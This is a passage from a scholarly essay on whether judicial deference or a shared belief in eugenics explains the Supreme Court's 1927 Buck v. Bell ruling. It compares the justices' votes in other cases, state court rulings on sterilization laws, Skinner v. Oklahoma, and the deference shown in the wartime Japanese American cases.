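Chief Justice William Howard Taft assigned the opinion to Holmes with a note, which Thompson quotes: "Some of the brethren are troubled by the case, especially Butler." He suggested that Holmes lessen "the shock many may feel over such a remedy" by fully describing the care Virginia had taken to avoid hasty action and the operation's lack of danger. Taft thought the strongest argument that the law was necessary and reasonable was "the facts in three generations."

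Holmes's opinion fits these suggestions. He spent a whole paragraph on the hearings and appeals, praised the "very careful provisions" that protected patients, and wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough."

Because Taft wrote of "some" colleagues, at least one justice besides Pierce Butler seems to have been uneasy but voted with Holmes anyway. This counts against a simple version of the shared-prejudice explanation, in which the justices had no doubts to suppress. But Taft did not say what troubled them. He evidently expected reassurance about procedure and safety to help, and a justice worried about those things could still have thought eugenics was sound. Taft himself seems to have weighed the case for the policy and found it convincing. The facts that convinced him were mostly false, so his note also supports the view that bad information contributed to the ruling.

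In the spring of 1927, Holmes told his friend Harold Laski, an English political theorist, that colleagues had suggested changes to his rhetoric in Buck v. Bell and that he had used short, rather brutal words on purpose. Ten days after the decision, he wrote to Laski that in upholding the sterilization law he had felt he was "getting near to the first principle of real reform."

Holmes had supported eugenics for years before Buck v. Bell. Although he was generally skeptical about morality, he wrote in a 1915 law review article that society could be regenerated only "by taking in hand life and trying to build a race," not by tinkering with property. He called this his starting point for an ideal for the law. The article suggests that he would have upheld Virginia's statute even if he had been free to follow his own opinion.

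### The ticket resale case

On February 28, 1927, nine weeks before *Buck*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on a 1922 New York law that barred ticket brokers from reselling a theater ticket for more than fifty cents above the printed price. A broker that sold about 300,000 tickets a year had challenged the law, and it won by five votes to four in *Tyson & Brother v. Banton*.

George Sutherland wrote for the majority. Under the Court's precedents, a state could regulate prices that affected the public interest, and New York's legislature had declared that ticket prices did. Sutherland wrote that this declaration did not bind the judges. He reviewed the history himself and concluded that theaters were private businesses whose prices a state could not fix. He admitted some fraud and extortion in the trade. But the law also restricted honest brokers, and he objected to spreading "an all-inclusive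 net" that was sure to entangle the innocent and might catch a few wrongdoers. He warned that such measures begin on the ground of necessity, continue because they are expedient, and end as a matter of course.

Sutherland then joined Holmes's opinion in *Buck* without writing one of his own. The state court's order rested on a finding that Buck was the "probable potential parent of socially inadequate offspring." A judge who objected to laws that also catch the innocent might have asked how likely she was to have such children.

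Harlan Stone's dissent in the ticket case shows how a deferential justice reasoned. He asked only whether any facts could justify the law, and he found many that did. Brokers were buying up the best seats in Manhattan's theaters, usually the first fifteen rows, often before the producers had chosen a cast, and then charging extortionate prices. Stone wrote that reasonable people might disagree about the economics, and that choosing between their views was the legislature's job. Edward Sanford dissented on similar grounds.

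Holmes went further in a dissent that Brandeis joined, writing that a state legislature "can do whatever it sees fit to do" unless an express constitutional prohibition stops it. He was "far from saying" that the ticket law was wise or rational, but he wrote that this was "not my affair."

Holmes wrote that way when he voted for a law he didn't admire, but he wrote nothing similar in *Buck*. His ticket dissent suggests that deference alone would have led him to uphold Virginia's law, whatever he thought of eugenics. His letters and his 1915 article suggest that his views on eugenics alone would also have been enough.

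The other votes are more revealing. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Reports Volume 273* (1927) names the nine justices who were sitting when the Court decided the ticket case, and the same nine decided *Buck*:

| Justice | New York's limit on ticket resale prices | Virginia's sterilization law |
|---|---|---|
| William Howard Taft | Strike down | Uphold |
| Willis Van Devanter | Strike down | Uphold |
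| James McReynolds | Strike down | Uphold |
| George Sutherland | Strike down (wrote the opinion) | Uphold |
| Pierce Butler | Strike down | Dissented |
| Oliver Wendell Holmes | Uphold | Uphold (wrote the opinion) |
| Louis Brandeis | Uphold | Uphold |
| Harlan Stone | Uphold | Uphold |
| Edward Sanford | Uphold | Uphold |

Holmes, Brandeis, Stone and Sanford deferred to New York's legislature and then voted for Virginia. Their four votes were one short of a majority, so Virginia needed at least one justice who had just refused to defer to New York. Four of those justices voted for Virginia: Taft, Van Devanter, McReynolds and Sutherland. If they had refused to defer to Virginia too and had joined Butler, Buck would have won five to four.

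These votes count against the view that *Buck* came from a Court with a general habit of deferring, since most of its members had no such habit. They also give reason to doubt that less deference would be a reliable remedy, because four of the five justices who had not deferred in the ticket case approved sterilization, as did all four who had.

### Did health laws get special treatment?

Defenders of the deference explanation can reasonably reply that the Court's doctrine treated health laws differently from laws on prices and wages. Sutherland made a similar distinction in the ticket case. He wrote that a state could license theaters and regulate them to keep order and protect morals, but that the power to fix prices was a separate matter. A justice who thought this way could refuse to defer on ticket prices and still defer on sterilization.

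The law professor David Bernstein (2024) supports this view of the doctrine in *Social and Economic Legislation during the Taft Court*, finding that most justices in the early twentieth century deferred significantly to laws that states presented as health measures. The famous exception is *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Critics have long accused the majority of ignoring the facts about bakers' health, but Bernstein answers that the only evidence on the subject came from the baker who challenged the law, and that it showed baking to be about as healthy as other common trades. Law & Liberty's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Substantive Due Process* also describes courts of the period as often more deferential than Holmes made them sound.

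On this reading, Taft, Van Devanter, McReynolds and Sutherland were consistent. They expected a good reason for price controls but accepted a health law unless the challenger brought evidence against it, and Buck's lawyer had brought none. Deference can then explain their votes, as long as they deferred on health laws and not in general.

In *Jay Burns Baking v. Bryan* (1924), seven justices struck down a Nebraska law on the weight of bread. Butler wrote for the majority that a tolerance of one ounce per loaf was too strict, and that shoppers were unlikely to mistake a much smaller loaf for a one-pound loaf. Years later he wrote a unanimous opinion upholding a law that allowed three ounces. Bernstein takes this as proof that the justices paid attention to the details of each law and were not simply hostile to regulation. His argument is persuasive for the bread cases, but justices who could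 examine the weight of a loaf this closely could also have asked how anyone knew that Carrie Buck's condition was hereditary. It is odd that none of them did, except perhaps Butler.

Bernstein was replying to Robert Post, a Yale law professor who spent thirty-five years on a history of the Taft Court. Post thinks that the conservative justices wanted to restore normal life after the First World War, during which the federal government had taken over the railroads and set the price of food, and that they judged a regulation largely by whether it offended common ideas of ordinary life. In an interview for the National Constitution Center's *The Taft Court* (2023), he added that all of them except perhaps Holmes believed that citizens had to be independent in order to be moral. They protected property because they thought owning it built character. Fleming's *The Taft and Roberts Courts' Quests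 for Returns to Conservative "Normalcy"* (2024) quotes Post's conclusion that these justices saw both economic and personal liberty as necessary for "personal independence and adult moral agency."

Post's reading seems to me to fit *Buck* better than Bernstein's does.

It was easy to picture a ticket broker or a baker as an independent adult whose freedom the state was restricting. Officials had labeled Buck as someone who could never be independent. If the justices accepted that label, they would have seen little of the liberty they cared about in her case, and prejudice about "feebleminded" people would have decided their votes even though they were applying their usual principles.

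The justices might even have thought that the law made Buck freer. Strode told the Court that Virginia already prevented her from having children by confining her apart from men. He said the operation would restore her to "liberty, freedom and happiness" outside the institution. The statute likewise described sterilized inmates who could leave and support themselves. A judge who valued independence and believed what Virginia said about Buck could have voted for the operation because he thought it would make her more independent.

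Brandeis's vote is the hardest of the eight to explain. Post says that Holmes deferred to legislatures because they expressed whatever opinion was dominant, while Brandeis deferred because he respected self-government. Brandeis could therefore vote, and sometimes did, against a legislature he thought was damaging people's capacity to be citizens. He did not do so in *Buck*, and he wrote nothing to explain why. A year later, his dissent in *Olmstead v. United States*, which became famous for its defense of privacy, cited *Buck* as an example of the modern regulation that the Constitution allows.

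### When the Court protected unpopular people

In several cases of the 1920s, justices who refused to defer to legislatures protected people whom those legislatures had singled out. What the justices protected depended a good deal on their existing concerns.

In *Adkins v. Children's Hospital* (1923), the Court struck down a minimum wage for women in the District of Columbia by five to three, with Brandeis not taking part. Sutherland wrote that women no longer needed special protection in making contracts. Bernstein stresses that as a senator Sutherland had led the push for the Nineteenth Amendment, which gave women the vote, and that he was an ally of the feminist Alice Paul, who opposed wage laws that covered only women. Supporters of such laws included eugenicists who thought that working women weakened the race. Sutherland therefore relied on his own judgment to reject a law that some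 eugenicists wanted, and his years of work for women's rights led him to do so. No one on the Court had done similar work for people in institutions.

The votes in the table don't divide the justices into two fixed groups. Taft, for example, was willing to defer on women's wages in 1923, when he dissented in *Adkins*, but not on ticket prices in 1927.

The schooling cases are the best evidence that independent judgment could overcome prejudice. After the First World War, Nebraska banned teaching German and other modern languages to young children. The Court struck the law down in *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923). Holmes dissented, and Sutherland joined him. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), a unanimous Court struck down an Oregon law that required children to attend public schools and would have closed Catholic ones. In *Farrington v. Tokushige*, decided a week before the ticket case, the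 Court unanimously blocked Hawaii's strict controls on foreign-language schools, most of which taught Japanese. It said that a Japanese parent had the same constitutional protection as anyone else.

McReynolds wrote all three opinions, and Post calls him one of the great bigots in the Court's history. The deference explanation predicts that even a prejudiced judge will strike down a law if he does not defer, and McReynolds comes close to being that judge. He is an imperfect test because he was best known for his hostility to Jews and Black people, and these laws were aimed at Germans, Catholics and Japanese. But tolerance can't have been his motive. Post argues that McReynolds thought long custom left children's education to their parents, and that he resented legislatures that interfered.

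McReynolds's vote in *Buck* is even more striking given what he had written in *Meyer*. There he said that constitutional liberty includes the right to marry, establish a home and bring up children. He also discussed Plato's plan for an ideal state, in which officials would raise the children of good parents and put away those of inferior ones, and wrote that no American legislature could impose such a plan without violating the Constitution. Whitehead told the justices that a ruling for Virginia would set up "Plato's Republic." But the official report's summary of his argument cites neither *Meyer* nor *Pierce*, the two decisions most likely to have reminded McReynolds of his own words.

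The Court's record in cases about race was mixed. It sided with Black voters in *Nixon v. Herndon*. In November 1927, in *Gong Lum v. Rice*, the same nine justices unanimously let Mississippi exclude Martha Lum, an American citizen of Chinese descent, from a white school. Taft wrote that earlier decisions had settled the question and left it to the states. The Court had also upheld state laws that stopped landowners from leasing land to Japanese and Chinese immigrants. Stone, who would write the *Hirabayashi* opinion sixteen years later, listed those rulings in his ticket dissent among the ordinary restrictions on property that the Court had accepted, alongside zoning and Sunday closing laws.

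Within nine months in 1927, the same nine justices protected Japanese-language schools and Black voters but ruled against Carrie Buck and Martha Lum. Neither their deference nor their prejudices can have changed much in that time. The claims that succeeded involved rights the justices already recognized, such as a parent's control over schooling or a citizen's vote. Lum challenged school segregation, which the justices were used to, and Buck challenged sterilization, which was presented to them as a kind of vaccination.

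### Butler's dissent

Butler was the only justice who voted against the state in both the ticket case and *Buck*. The official report records his dissent in one sentence, "Mr. Justice Butler dissents."

Thompson, who considers the question at length, finds it difficult to tell how much the Catholic Church's position influenced Butler's work as a judge. Butler was the only Catholic on the Court, and many people have assumed that he voted as one. That is a reasonable guess, because Catholics strongly opposed sterilization and Butler had said publicly that morality could not be separated from religion. But he had also insisted before his appointment that he did not want to sit as the representative of any creed.

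Butler's legal views could have led him to the same vote. He was suspicious of government intrusion into private life, and he had dissented alone when the Court let a state seize liquor that its owner had acquired lawfully before Prohibition. In a 1926 bail case that he heard as a justice, he had defended the legal rights of bootleggers. He also respected precedent, and most state courts that had ruled on sterilization laws had struck them down. Thompson suggests that Butler, who had been one of the most feared cross-examiners in Minnesota, may also have noticed how little Buck's lawyer had done for her.

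Sympathy for outcasts is a less likely motive for Butler's dissent in Buck v. Bell. He wrote the decisions that upheld the laws against Japanese landholding. In 1934 the Court ruled that immigration officials could not exclude a woman because of her affair with a married man, and Butler dissented. He therefore probably did not take a lenient view of the promiscuity Virginia had alleged against Buck.

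Walter Berns, in *Buck v. Bell: Due Process of Law?* (1953), joked that we do not know whether Butler thought three generations of imbeciles were not enough or thought the number didn't matter. This uncertainty limits how much his vote can prove. If he dissented because his religion had kept him from believing in eugenics, then the justice without the prejudice voted differently, as the shared-prejudice explanation predicts. If he dissented because he wanted better reasons from a state before it took away someone's liberty, then he was the kind of independent judge Buck needed under the deference explanation.

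## How other courts ruled on sterilization laws

Pierce Butler dissented alone in *Buck*, but judges had already struck down a sterilization law in seven of the nine states where they ruled on such laws between 1912 and 1925. These judges belonged to much the same generation as Holmes and his colleagues and could read the same scientists. If a shared belief in eugenics had been enough to decide these cases, the states should have won most of them. These rulings are the strongest evidence for the deference explanation.

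### The rulings from 1912 to 1925

In the month that the Supreme Court decided *Buck*, Aronoff (1927) surveyed the rulings on sterilization laws in *The Constitutionality of Asexualization Legislation in the United States*. He counted only the ruling from the highest court each case had reached, and found that the states had won three of ten.

| State | Year | Court | Outcome | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
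| Washington | 1912 | State supreme court | Upheld | Sterilization was not a "cruel" punishment |
| New Jersey | 1913 | State supreme court | Struck down | Equal protection |
| Iowa | 1914 | Federal trial court | Struck down | Cruel and unusual punishment; no hearing |
| Michigan | 1918 | State supreme court | Struck down | Equal protection |
| New York | 1918 | State trial court, affirmed on appeal | Struck down | Equal protection |
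| Nevada | 1918 | Federal trial court | Struck down | Cruel or unusual punishment |
| Indiana | 1921 | State supreme court | Struck down | No hearing |
| Oregon | 1921 | County trial court | Struck down | Equal protection; inadequate hearing |
| Michigan (new law) | 1925 | State supreme court | Upheld, except for one clause | Police power; fair hearing |
| Virginia | 1925 | State's highest court | Upheld | Police power; fair hearing |

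Courts refused to uphold sterilization laws in seven states, the same figure Berns gives. *Haynes v Lapeer Circuit Judge* (2009), an article in the *Michigan Bar Journal*, also reports at least seven losses out of nine, although it calls them all state court cases and two were federal. Michigan is in the table twice because it lost a case over one law and won a case over another.

A count of six leaves out either Oregon, whose ruling does not appear in any official law report, or Iowa. Iowa repealed its law while its appeal was pending, and in *Berry v. Davis* (1917) the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the trial court for that reason, without deciding whether the law had been constitutional. Holmes wrote that opinion, so he knew ten years before *Buck* that federal judges had found a sterilization law unconstitutional.

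Of the seven rulings, the three most relevant to Carrie Buck came from New Jersey, Michigan and New York, where the states wanted to sterilize institutionalized people who were not criminals. Before 1925, the states lost all three cases. The Iowa, Nevada and Indiana cases involved prisoners, so judges could object that sterilization was a cruel punishment. Buck had committed no crime, and courts in New York and Michigan held that the ban on cruel punishments did not apply to patients like her.

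### The equal protection argument

In 1912, New Jersey's board of examiners ordered an operation on Alice Smith's fallopian tubes to sterilize her. She had epilepsy and had lived in a state institution for ten years. The New Jersey Supreme Court set the order aside in *Smith v. Board of Examiners of Feeble-Minded* (1913), and several later courts adopted its reasoning.

Justice Garrison started from the settled rule that a legislature may write a law for some people and not others only if the difference between them is relevant to the law's purpose. New Jersey wanted to prevent the birth of children with inherited defects, but it chose whom to sterilize by where they lived. The board could order an operation on a woman with epilepsy in a state institution but not on one living at home, although both are equally likely to pass on the condition, if it is hereditary at all.

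New Jersey's law also applied to the group in which, by the state's own reasoning, sterilization would prevent the fewest births. Garrison pointed out that far more people with these conditions lived outside institutions than inside, and that those outside had much more opportunity to have children. A properly run institution kept its patients from having any.

Judge Rudd, in New York, found a further inequality in his state's law. It made sterilizing anyone without medical need a crime, except when the board ordered it. The criminal law therefore protected a young man living with his parents, while the board could force the operation on one with the same condition in a state asylum.

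A judge could accept this argument and still believe in eugenics, because it concerns only whom the state selects. Garrison also worried that if a state could sterilize epileptics for the good of society, it would be hard to set a legal limit. He suggested that legislatures might move on to people with contagious diseases or to an unpopular race. But he said he was deciding the case on a ground that did not require him to settle how far government may go.

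In *Justice Holmes, Buck v. Bell, and the History of Equal Protection* (2005), Stephen Siegel reviewed the sterilization cases before *Buck* and found that equal protection had been the strongest claim available to people resisting the operation. He also collected many cases, from both before and after *Buck*, in which the Supreme Court struck down laws on this ground. Siegel disputes the assumption that the clause counted for little at the time, which many scholars have drawn from Holmes's remark in *Buck* that equal protection was the last resort of constitutional lawyers.

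In *The Lost History of Governance and Equal Protection*, Nourse and Maguire (2009) estimate how common equal protection arguments were by searching Supreme Court decisions from 1900 to 1930. They found 745 that mentioned "equal protection" and about 100 that mentioned a "right to property" or "right to contract", the ideas people usually associate with that Court. They admit that the search is crude and that far more equal protection claims failed than succeeded. Corporations often brought these claims.

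The justices in *Buck* therefore had a working doctrine they could have used, and they knew how other courts had applied it to sterilization, because Whitehead's argument for Buck cited both the New Jersey ruling and Michigan's ruling of 1918. Existing law did not force them to uphold Virginia's statute, but this does not explain why they declined to follow those courts. A justice might have thought that legislatures deserve wide latitude in deciding whom a law covers. He might also have seen nothing very unfair in sterilizing the patients whom the state could most easily reach.

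### Judges who doubted the science or hated the method

In *Osborn v. Thomson* (1918), Judge Rudd of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, heard more scientific evidence than any of the other judges. He reviewed a plan to sterilize Frank Osborn, a physically strong 22-year-old who had spent about half his life in an asylum. The three doctors on the state's board had chosen Osborn. One testified that they had examined him only somewhat superficially. Another had never seen the operation or studied the subject.

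The asylum's superintendent, who had observed 5,000 feebleminded patients, said he knew of none among his current 1,300 for whom the operation would be desirable. Walter Fernald, the Massachusetts specialist, warned that sterilized patients released into the community would spread venereal disease. He had never seen an authoritative medical report supporting the claims of success from Indiana. The eugenicists' testimony did not help the state either. Charles Davenport of the Eugenics Record Office testified that he had never advocated the operation and would rather keep the sexes apart. Another student of eugenics would recommend it only for people who consented.

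Rudd concluded that the doctors on the board "apparently know very little about the subject" and reversed their decision on the facts. He then struck down the statute, calling its tendency "almost inhuman in its nature."

If the deference explanation is right, this is what should happen when a judge examines the evidence himself. Davenport's testimony gave even a judge who believed in eugenics reasons to stop the operation, so the outcome did not depend on finding one who rejected it. The result did require a lawyer who called witnesses, which Buck's lawyer did not do. The case can't show whether the testimony changed Rudd's mind, because he may have disliked the law before he heard it.

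In *Davis v. Berry* (1914), the Iowa judges did not need experts to object to a law that required sterilization for anyone twice convicted of a felony. Iowa's felonies included breaking an electric globe and unfastening a strap on a harness. Judge Smith McPherson wrote that the humiliation would follow a man for life and added, "This belongs to the Dark Ages." He also wrote that everyone agreed society would be better off if some men had no children. The method revolted him, and he doubted that many such children were being born, but he did not dispute that parents could pass on mental weakness or criminal tendencies.

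Justice Howard Wiest made the most direct attack on the science when he and two colleagues dissented from the 1925 decision upholding Michigan's second law. Wiest said he did not want to intrude on the legislature but would not hesitate to examine the whole subject. He traced the theory back to a monk's experiments with peas and doubted the monk would have recognized it. He argued that doctors could not agree on what feeblemindedness was or reliably tell an inherited case from one that followed an injury or illness. "Every method yet devised is uncertain, has supporters and detractors," he wrote. He also quoted the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had said earlier that year that nobody made rasher statements about human heredity than Americans.

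Wiest's example shows that a judge in the 1920s could recognize much of what was wrong with the case for eugenics by reading published work. But he got some of the biology wrong. He insisted that sterilization was the same as castration, and described the ailments of eunuchs to show what patients would suffer. His example therefore also shows that a judge who trusts his own reading of the science can reach a good result partly for bad reasons.

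Aronoff, who supported sterilization, thought repulsion was behind nearly all of these rulings, whatever legal grounds the judges gave. He compared the New Jersey opinion with Holmes's and concluded that both courts had decided first and found their arguments afterwards. He had an interest in portraying the other side as squeamish. Still, if he was right, the outcomes depended on how judges felt about the policy, as the shared-prejudice explanation predicts. The courts that ruled against sterilization would then have done so because they did not share the prejudice, and their rulings would be little evidence of how deference affects outcomes.

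### Judges who wanted a better law

Several judges objected to a sterilization law's wording without rejecting sterilization itself. In *Mickle v. Henrichs* (1918), a federal judge stopped Nevada from sterilizing a convicted rapist with epilepsy. Washington's court had allowed the same punishment in *State v. Feilen* (1912), reading its constitution's ban on "cruel" punishments as a ban on physical torture. Nevada's constitution banned punishments that were "cruel or unusual", and the judge relied partly on that difference. He added that "it may be lawful" to prevent "degenerates" from having children, as long as the law was reasonable and applied to all of them alike.

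Michigan gives the best comparison, because some of the same judges ruled on two versions of its law. In 1915 the head of an institution at Lapeer asked permission to sterilize Nora Reynolds, a 27-year-old patient with two children. The trial judge refused, though he called the law's aim "much to be desired," according to the *Michigan Bar Journal* article. The Michigan Supreme Court unanimously agreed with him in 1918. Justice Steere, who wrote the opinion, accepted selective breeding as a proper use of the police power but objected that the law "carves a class out of a class" by covering only patients in state institutions.

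These judges accepted the policy's premise, but they checked the law for themselves and struck it down, as the deference explanation predicts. The case is less impressive as evidence because Michigan's attorney general had practically conceded that the law was unconstitutional, so the judges faced little opposition, and because the state soon fixed the problem. Its new law, enacted in 1923 and drafted by a University of Michigan law professor, covered anyone a probate court judged feebleminded, in or out of an institution.

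The court upheld the new law by five votes to three in *Smith v. Wayne Probate Judge* (1925), in which Willie Smith, 16, contested a sterilization order that his father had requested. Steere and Joseph Moore, who had both voted against the old law, were now in the majority. Their independent judgment had spared Nora Reynolds, but it did not protect other patients for long, because the legislature could meet their objection by making more people eligible for sterilization. Michigan eventually sterilized more than 3,000 people.

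Chief Justice McDonald's majority opinion is hard to classify, because he both agreed with the legislature and deferred to it. "Biological science has definitely demonstrated that feeble-mindedness is hereditary," he wrote, and he quoted experts to prove it. Later he described the belief that degenerates and criminals were endangering the race, and said that whether it was well founded was "not for this court to say." He would uphold the law unless he was convinced "beyond rational doubt" that nobody could prove what it required. (He took this test from *Adkins*, the minimum-wage case.)

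He was much less trusting about procedure. All five justices in the majority voted to cancel the order to sterilize Willie Smith because the probate judge had relied on three doctors' certificates without questioning any witnesses. They also struck down a clause that allowed the sterilization of feebleminded people too poor to support children, because it spared equally feebleminded people who had money.

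Justice George Clark cast the fifth vote in the majority, and his vote is the clearest example of deference in any of the sterilization cases. The law required proof that a person's future children would inherit a tendency to mental defect. Clark had "grave doubts" that anyone could prove this, but he thought judges should resolve their doubts in favor of a law, so he joined the majority "with reluctance." Shared prejudice does not explain well why a judge who doubted the central scientific claim voted for sterilization. If he had followed his doubts, the court would have divided four to four.

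The court split evenly shortly before *Buck*. Moore had resigned, and his successor voted against the law when it came up again. The tie left in force a lower court's order to sterilize Agnes Salloum. The statute and the rules about deferring to legislatures were the same as in 1925, and only one of the judges had changed. We don't know the new justice's reasons, but courts this evenly divided can't have been following a belief that every judge held.

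### How Virginia wrote its law

States lost seven of the first eight rulings but won both of those in 1925, partly because supporters of sterilization had learned from their defeats. Lombardo's *Eugenic Sterilization Laws* traces Virginia's 1924 statute to a model law Harry Laughlin published ten years earlier. Aubrey Strode had to write a version that would survive in court, and it answered most of the objections judges had raised.

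Because judges had called sterilization a cruel punishment, Virginia wrote its law to cover patients, whatever their criminal record, and presented the operation as being in their interest. The law also guaranteed them a hearing, and Berns describes it as "fairly glistening with safeguards." Indiana's 1907 law, by contrast, let two outside experts and an institution's managers decide whether to sterilize a prisoner. In *Williams v. Smith* (1921), the Indiana Supreme Court struck it down because the prisoner could not cross-examine those experts, call his own or dispute the science, according to the text that Teaching American History reprints.

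An Oregon court had set a stricter standard, holding that the power to have children was part of the "life" that the Fourteenth Amendment protects, and that a state needed proof beyond a reasonable doubt, as in a murder trial. Virginia did not require that much proof, and Aronoff thought no court could properly demand it.

Virginia's law still applied only to people in institutions, though, and courts had struck down earlier sterilization laws most often for that reason. Michigan had met this equal protection objection by extending its law to people outside institutions as well. Virginia instead argued that releasing sterilized patients made room for others, and Holmes accepted this. Aronoff also found the argument convincing, but Garrison had said in 1913 that the same idea did not deserve serious consideration.

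Better drafting therefore explains why any complaint about hearings or punishment failed, but not why Virginia won on equal protection. For that, the state needed judges who would accept an argument that another court had dismissed, and doctors and lawyers had since become more favorable to eugenics. Virginia's highest court examined the science no more closely than Holmes did. Berns found that it accepted the evidence of the colony's superintendent and his witnesses without question.

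### *Skinner v. Oklahoma*

Fifteen years after *Buck*, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down a sterilization law in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942). Oklahoma's 1935 law applied to people with three convictions for felonies "involving moral turpitude." Jack Skinner had one for stealing chickens and two for armed robbery. The state's supreme court had upheld the order to sterilize him, five to four.

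Justice William O. Douglas used the equal protection argument that Holmes had dismissed. Oklahoma's law exempted embezzlement. A stranger who took more than $20 from a shop's till and a clerk who took the same amount had both committed felonies and faced the same fines or prison terms, but only the stranger could be sterilized after a third conviction. The state did not try to show that thieves pass on criminal traits and embezzlers don't.

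Douglas agreed that states usually have wide freedom to classify crimes, and wrote that a difference in ordinary penalties would not have raised a serious federal question. But he called having children "one of the basic civil rights of man", and sterilization was permanent. Courts therefore had to apply "strict scrutiny" to the way a sterilization law selects people, meaning that judges examine the state's reasons themselves instead of presuming that good ones exist. A textbook chapter, *Skinner v. Oklahoma and the New Deal Court's Avoidance of Substantive Due Process*, calls this one of the first equal protection cases in which the Court applied strict scrutiny. It suggests that the justices avoided substantive due process because earlier judges had used that doctrine against economic regulation.

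The Court upheld a sterilization law in 1927 and struck one down in 1942. Less deference could explain the change, but so could the decline of eugenics, which had lost much of its standing by then. American neurologists had rejected the scientific case for it in the 1930s. Germany had passed a sterilization law in 1933 that borrowed from Laughlin's model, and by Lombardo's figures it led to more than 350,000 operations. Douglas warned that "in evil or reckless hands" the power to sterilize could make whole races disappear, though he named no country. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that it was uncertain whether the traits Oklahoma wanted to eliminate were heritable, and that a majority's right to conduct "biological experiments" on a minority had limits.

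These doubts were part of the reason for the stricter standard. Douglas cited the danger of abuse as a reason for strict scrutiny, and a justice who still thought of sterilization as a kind of vaccination would have seen no such danger. So we cannot separate the effect of strict scrutiny from the effect of the justices' opinion of eugenics. The Court also may not have needed the new standard to strike down Oklahoma's law. Garrison had struck down New Jersey's law without it, and Oklahoma's distinction between thieves and embezzlers was even harder to defend.

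Chief Justice Harlan Stone was the only member of the Court who had also voted in *Buck*. He wrote separately that equal protection was the wrong ground for the decision. He still believed that a state could sterilize people to stop them from passing on harmful tendencies, provided it made a proper inquiry first. Oklahoma had given Skinner a hearing on whether the operation would damage his health, but none on whether his criminality was heritable. Stone also said that courts could presume too much in a law's favor when personal liberty was at stake. His position was close to the Indiana court's in 1921, and he could hold it without changing his mind about eugenics or Carrie Buck.

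The 1942 justices never applied strict scrutiny to a law like Virginia's, which would have been necessary to test directly whether deference or prejudice caused the ruling in *Buck*. Jackson distinguished *Buck* by describing Carrie Buck as a person with "definite and observable characteristics" whose condition had lasted three generations in her family, so he still relied on Holmes's account of the facts. The Court has never overruled *Buck*, and states kept sterilizing people in institutions until the mid-1970s.

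## Whether the wartime Court deferred to the military or agreed with it

Eight of the nine justices who decided *Skinner* in June 1942 were still on the Court when it upheld the curfew on Japanese Americans a year later. In *Skinner*, they would not presume that Oklahoma had a good reason for sterilizing thieves but not embezzlers. In *Hirabayashi*, the curfew case, they asked only whether the Army had a "rational basis" for keeping citizens of Japanese ancestry indoors at night. Either deference to the Army or a belief that Japanese Americans were dangerous would explain the difference, and the justices' opinions contain evidence of both.

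### Rostow's charge and Justl's reply

Eugene Rostow published "The Japanese American Cases—A Disaster" in June 1945, six months after *Korematsu*. He complained that the justices had approved a military program without a factual record examining the reasons for it. Justl quotes him accusing them of assuming away "the main issue of the cases," which was how far judges should review military decisions.

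Rostow thought a proper record would have hurt the Army's case. The authorities had arrested many suspects right after Pearl Harbor. Nobody had proved any act of sabotage by a Japanese American before the removal began. By Rostow's count the Army waited five months before excluding anyone, a long time in an emergency. In Hawaii, which was in more danger than California, officials left most Japanese Americans alone.

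Justl uses these facts against Rostow, because the justices already had most of them from the lawyers' briefs. The Japanese American Citizens League told the Court that Lieutenant General DeWitt was "a confessed racist," and the American Civil Liberties Union's northern California branch argued that nobody could determine loyalty "along ethnic lines." If Rostow could recognize the flaws in the Army's case in 1945, so could the justices, and a lack of information did not force them to take the Army's word.

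Justl then divides what the government did into two decisions. Officials first decided that Japanese Americans posed a threat, and then decided what to do about it. A court shows perception deference when it accepts, without critical review, the government's judgment that a threat exists and how large it is. It shows means deference when it accepts the choice of response in the same way. A court can do either without the other and in any degree, so Justl pictures the two as the axes of a graph. He places several rulings on it:

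| Ruling | Deference on the threat | Deference on the means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ex parte Vallandigham* (1863), on the military trial of a civilian | High | High | Court said it had no power to review |
| *Hirabayashi* (1943) and *Korematsu* (1944) | Low | High | Convictions upheld |
| *Ebel v. Drum* (1943), on the exclusion of a German American | Low | High, had the judge reached the question | Order struck down |
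| *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), on the detention of an American as an enemy fighter | High | Low | Detainee entitled to a hearing |
| Reopening of Korematsu's case (1984) | Low | Low | Conviction vacated |

On Justl's account, the wartime justices examined the evidence, agreed with DeWitt that some Japanese Americans were dangerous, and only then left the response to the Army. Rostow, by contrast, thought the justices had failed to consider the threat for themselves. Justl recognizes that his account may make them look worse, since it is arguably worse to reach an invidious conclusion independently than to adopt someone else's. It would also bring the wartime rulings much closer to the shared-prejudice explanation.

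### Did the justices judge the threat for themselves?

Chief Justice Harlan Stone's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hirabayashi* offers considerable support for Justl's view. Stone recounted the Japanese victories from Pearl Harbor to the Java Sea. He noted that California held about a quarter of the country's major aircraft contracts by value, and that most people of Japanese descent in the United States lived in the three Pacific states. Then he listed their supposed ties to Japan. Many children went to Japanese language schools, about 10,000 had spent some of their school years in Japan, and Japanese law treated many of them as citizens. He defended the curfew itself only briefly, calling it "an obvious protection" against sabotage, which he said was easiest to commit in the dark.

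Justl treats this contrast as evidence that the Court examined the threat but deferred on the means. But Stone also mentioned that Hirabayashi did not deny that a curfew was suitable if the danger was real. Judges seldom spend long on undisputed points, so the Court's brief discussion of the means is weak evidence of deference.

The way Stone phrased his conclusions is a bigger problem for Justl. After listing the ties to Japan, he wrote that Congress and the Executive "could reasonably have concluded" that they encouraged attachment to Japan, but he did not write that the ties made Japanese Americans dangerous. He set aside "whatever views we may entertain" about the loyalty of these citizens and said the Court could not reject the military's judgment "as unfounded." Near the end, he wrote of the decision to impose the curfew, "Whether we would have made it is irrelevant." He also wrote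 that the Constitution gives the President and Congress discretion in war to judge the nature and extent of the danger as well as to choose the means of meeting it.

Justl admits that this last passage, taken alone, would amount to a high degree of perception deference. But he argues that Stone immediately went on to appraise the conditions of early 1942, and that a judge can't call a belief reasonable without weighing the facts behind it. He concedes that such review is not the same as deciding the matter afresh, but says it still involves second-guessing, so it isn't deference.

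However, Stone decided only whether a sensible general could have thought a threat existed, and declined to decide whether one did. Under Thayer's rule, judges similarly ask whether a rational legislator could have found a law constitutional. If asking that kind of question is not deference, then Thayer was not recommending deference and hardly any judge has ever practiced it.

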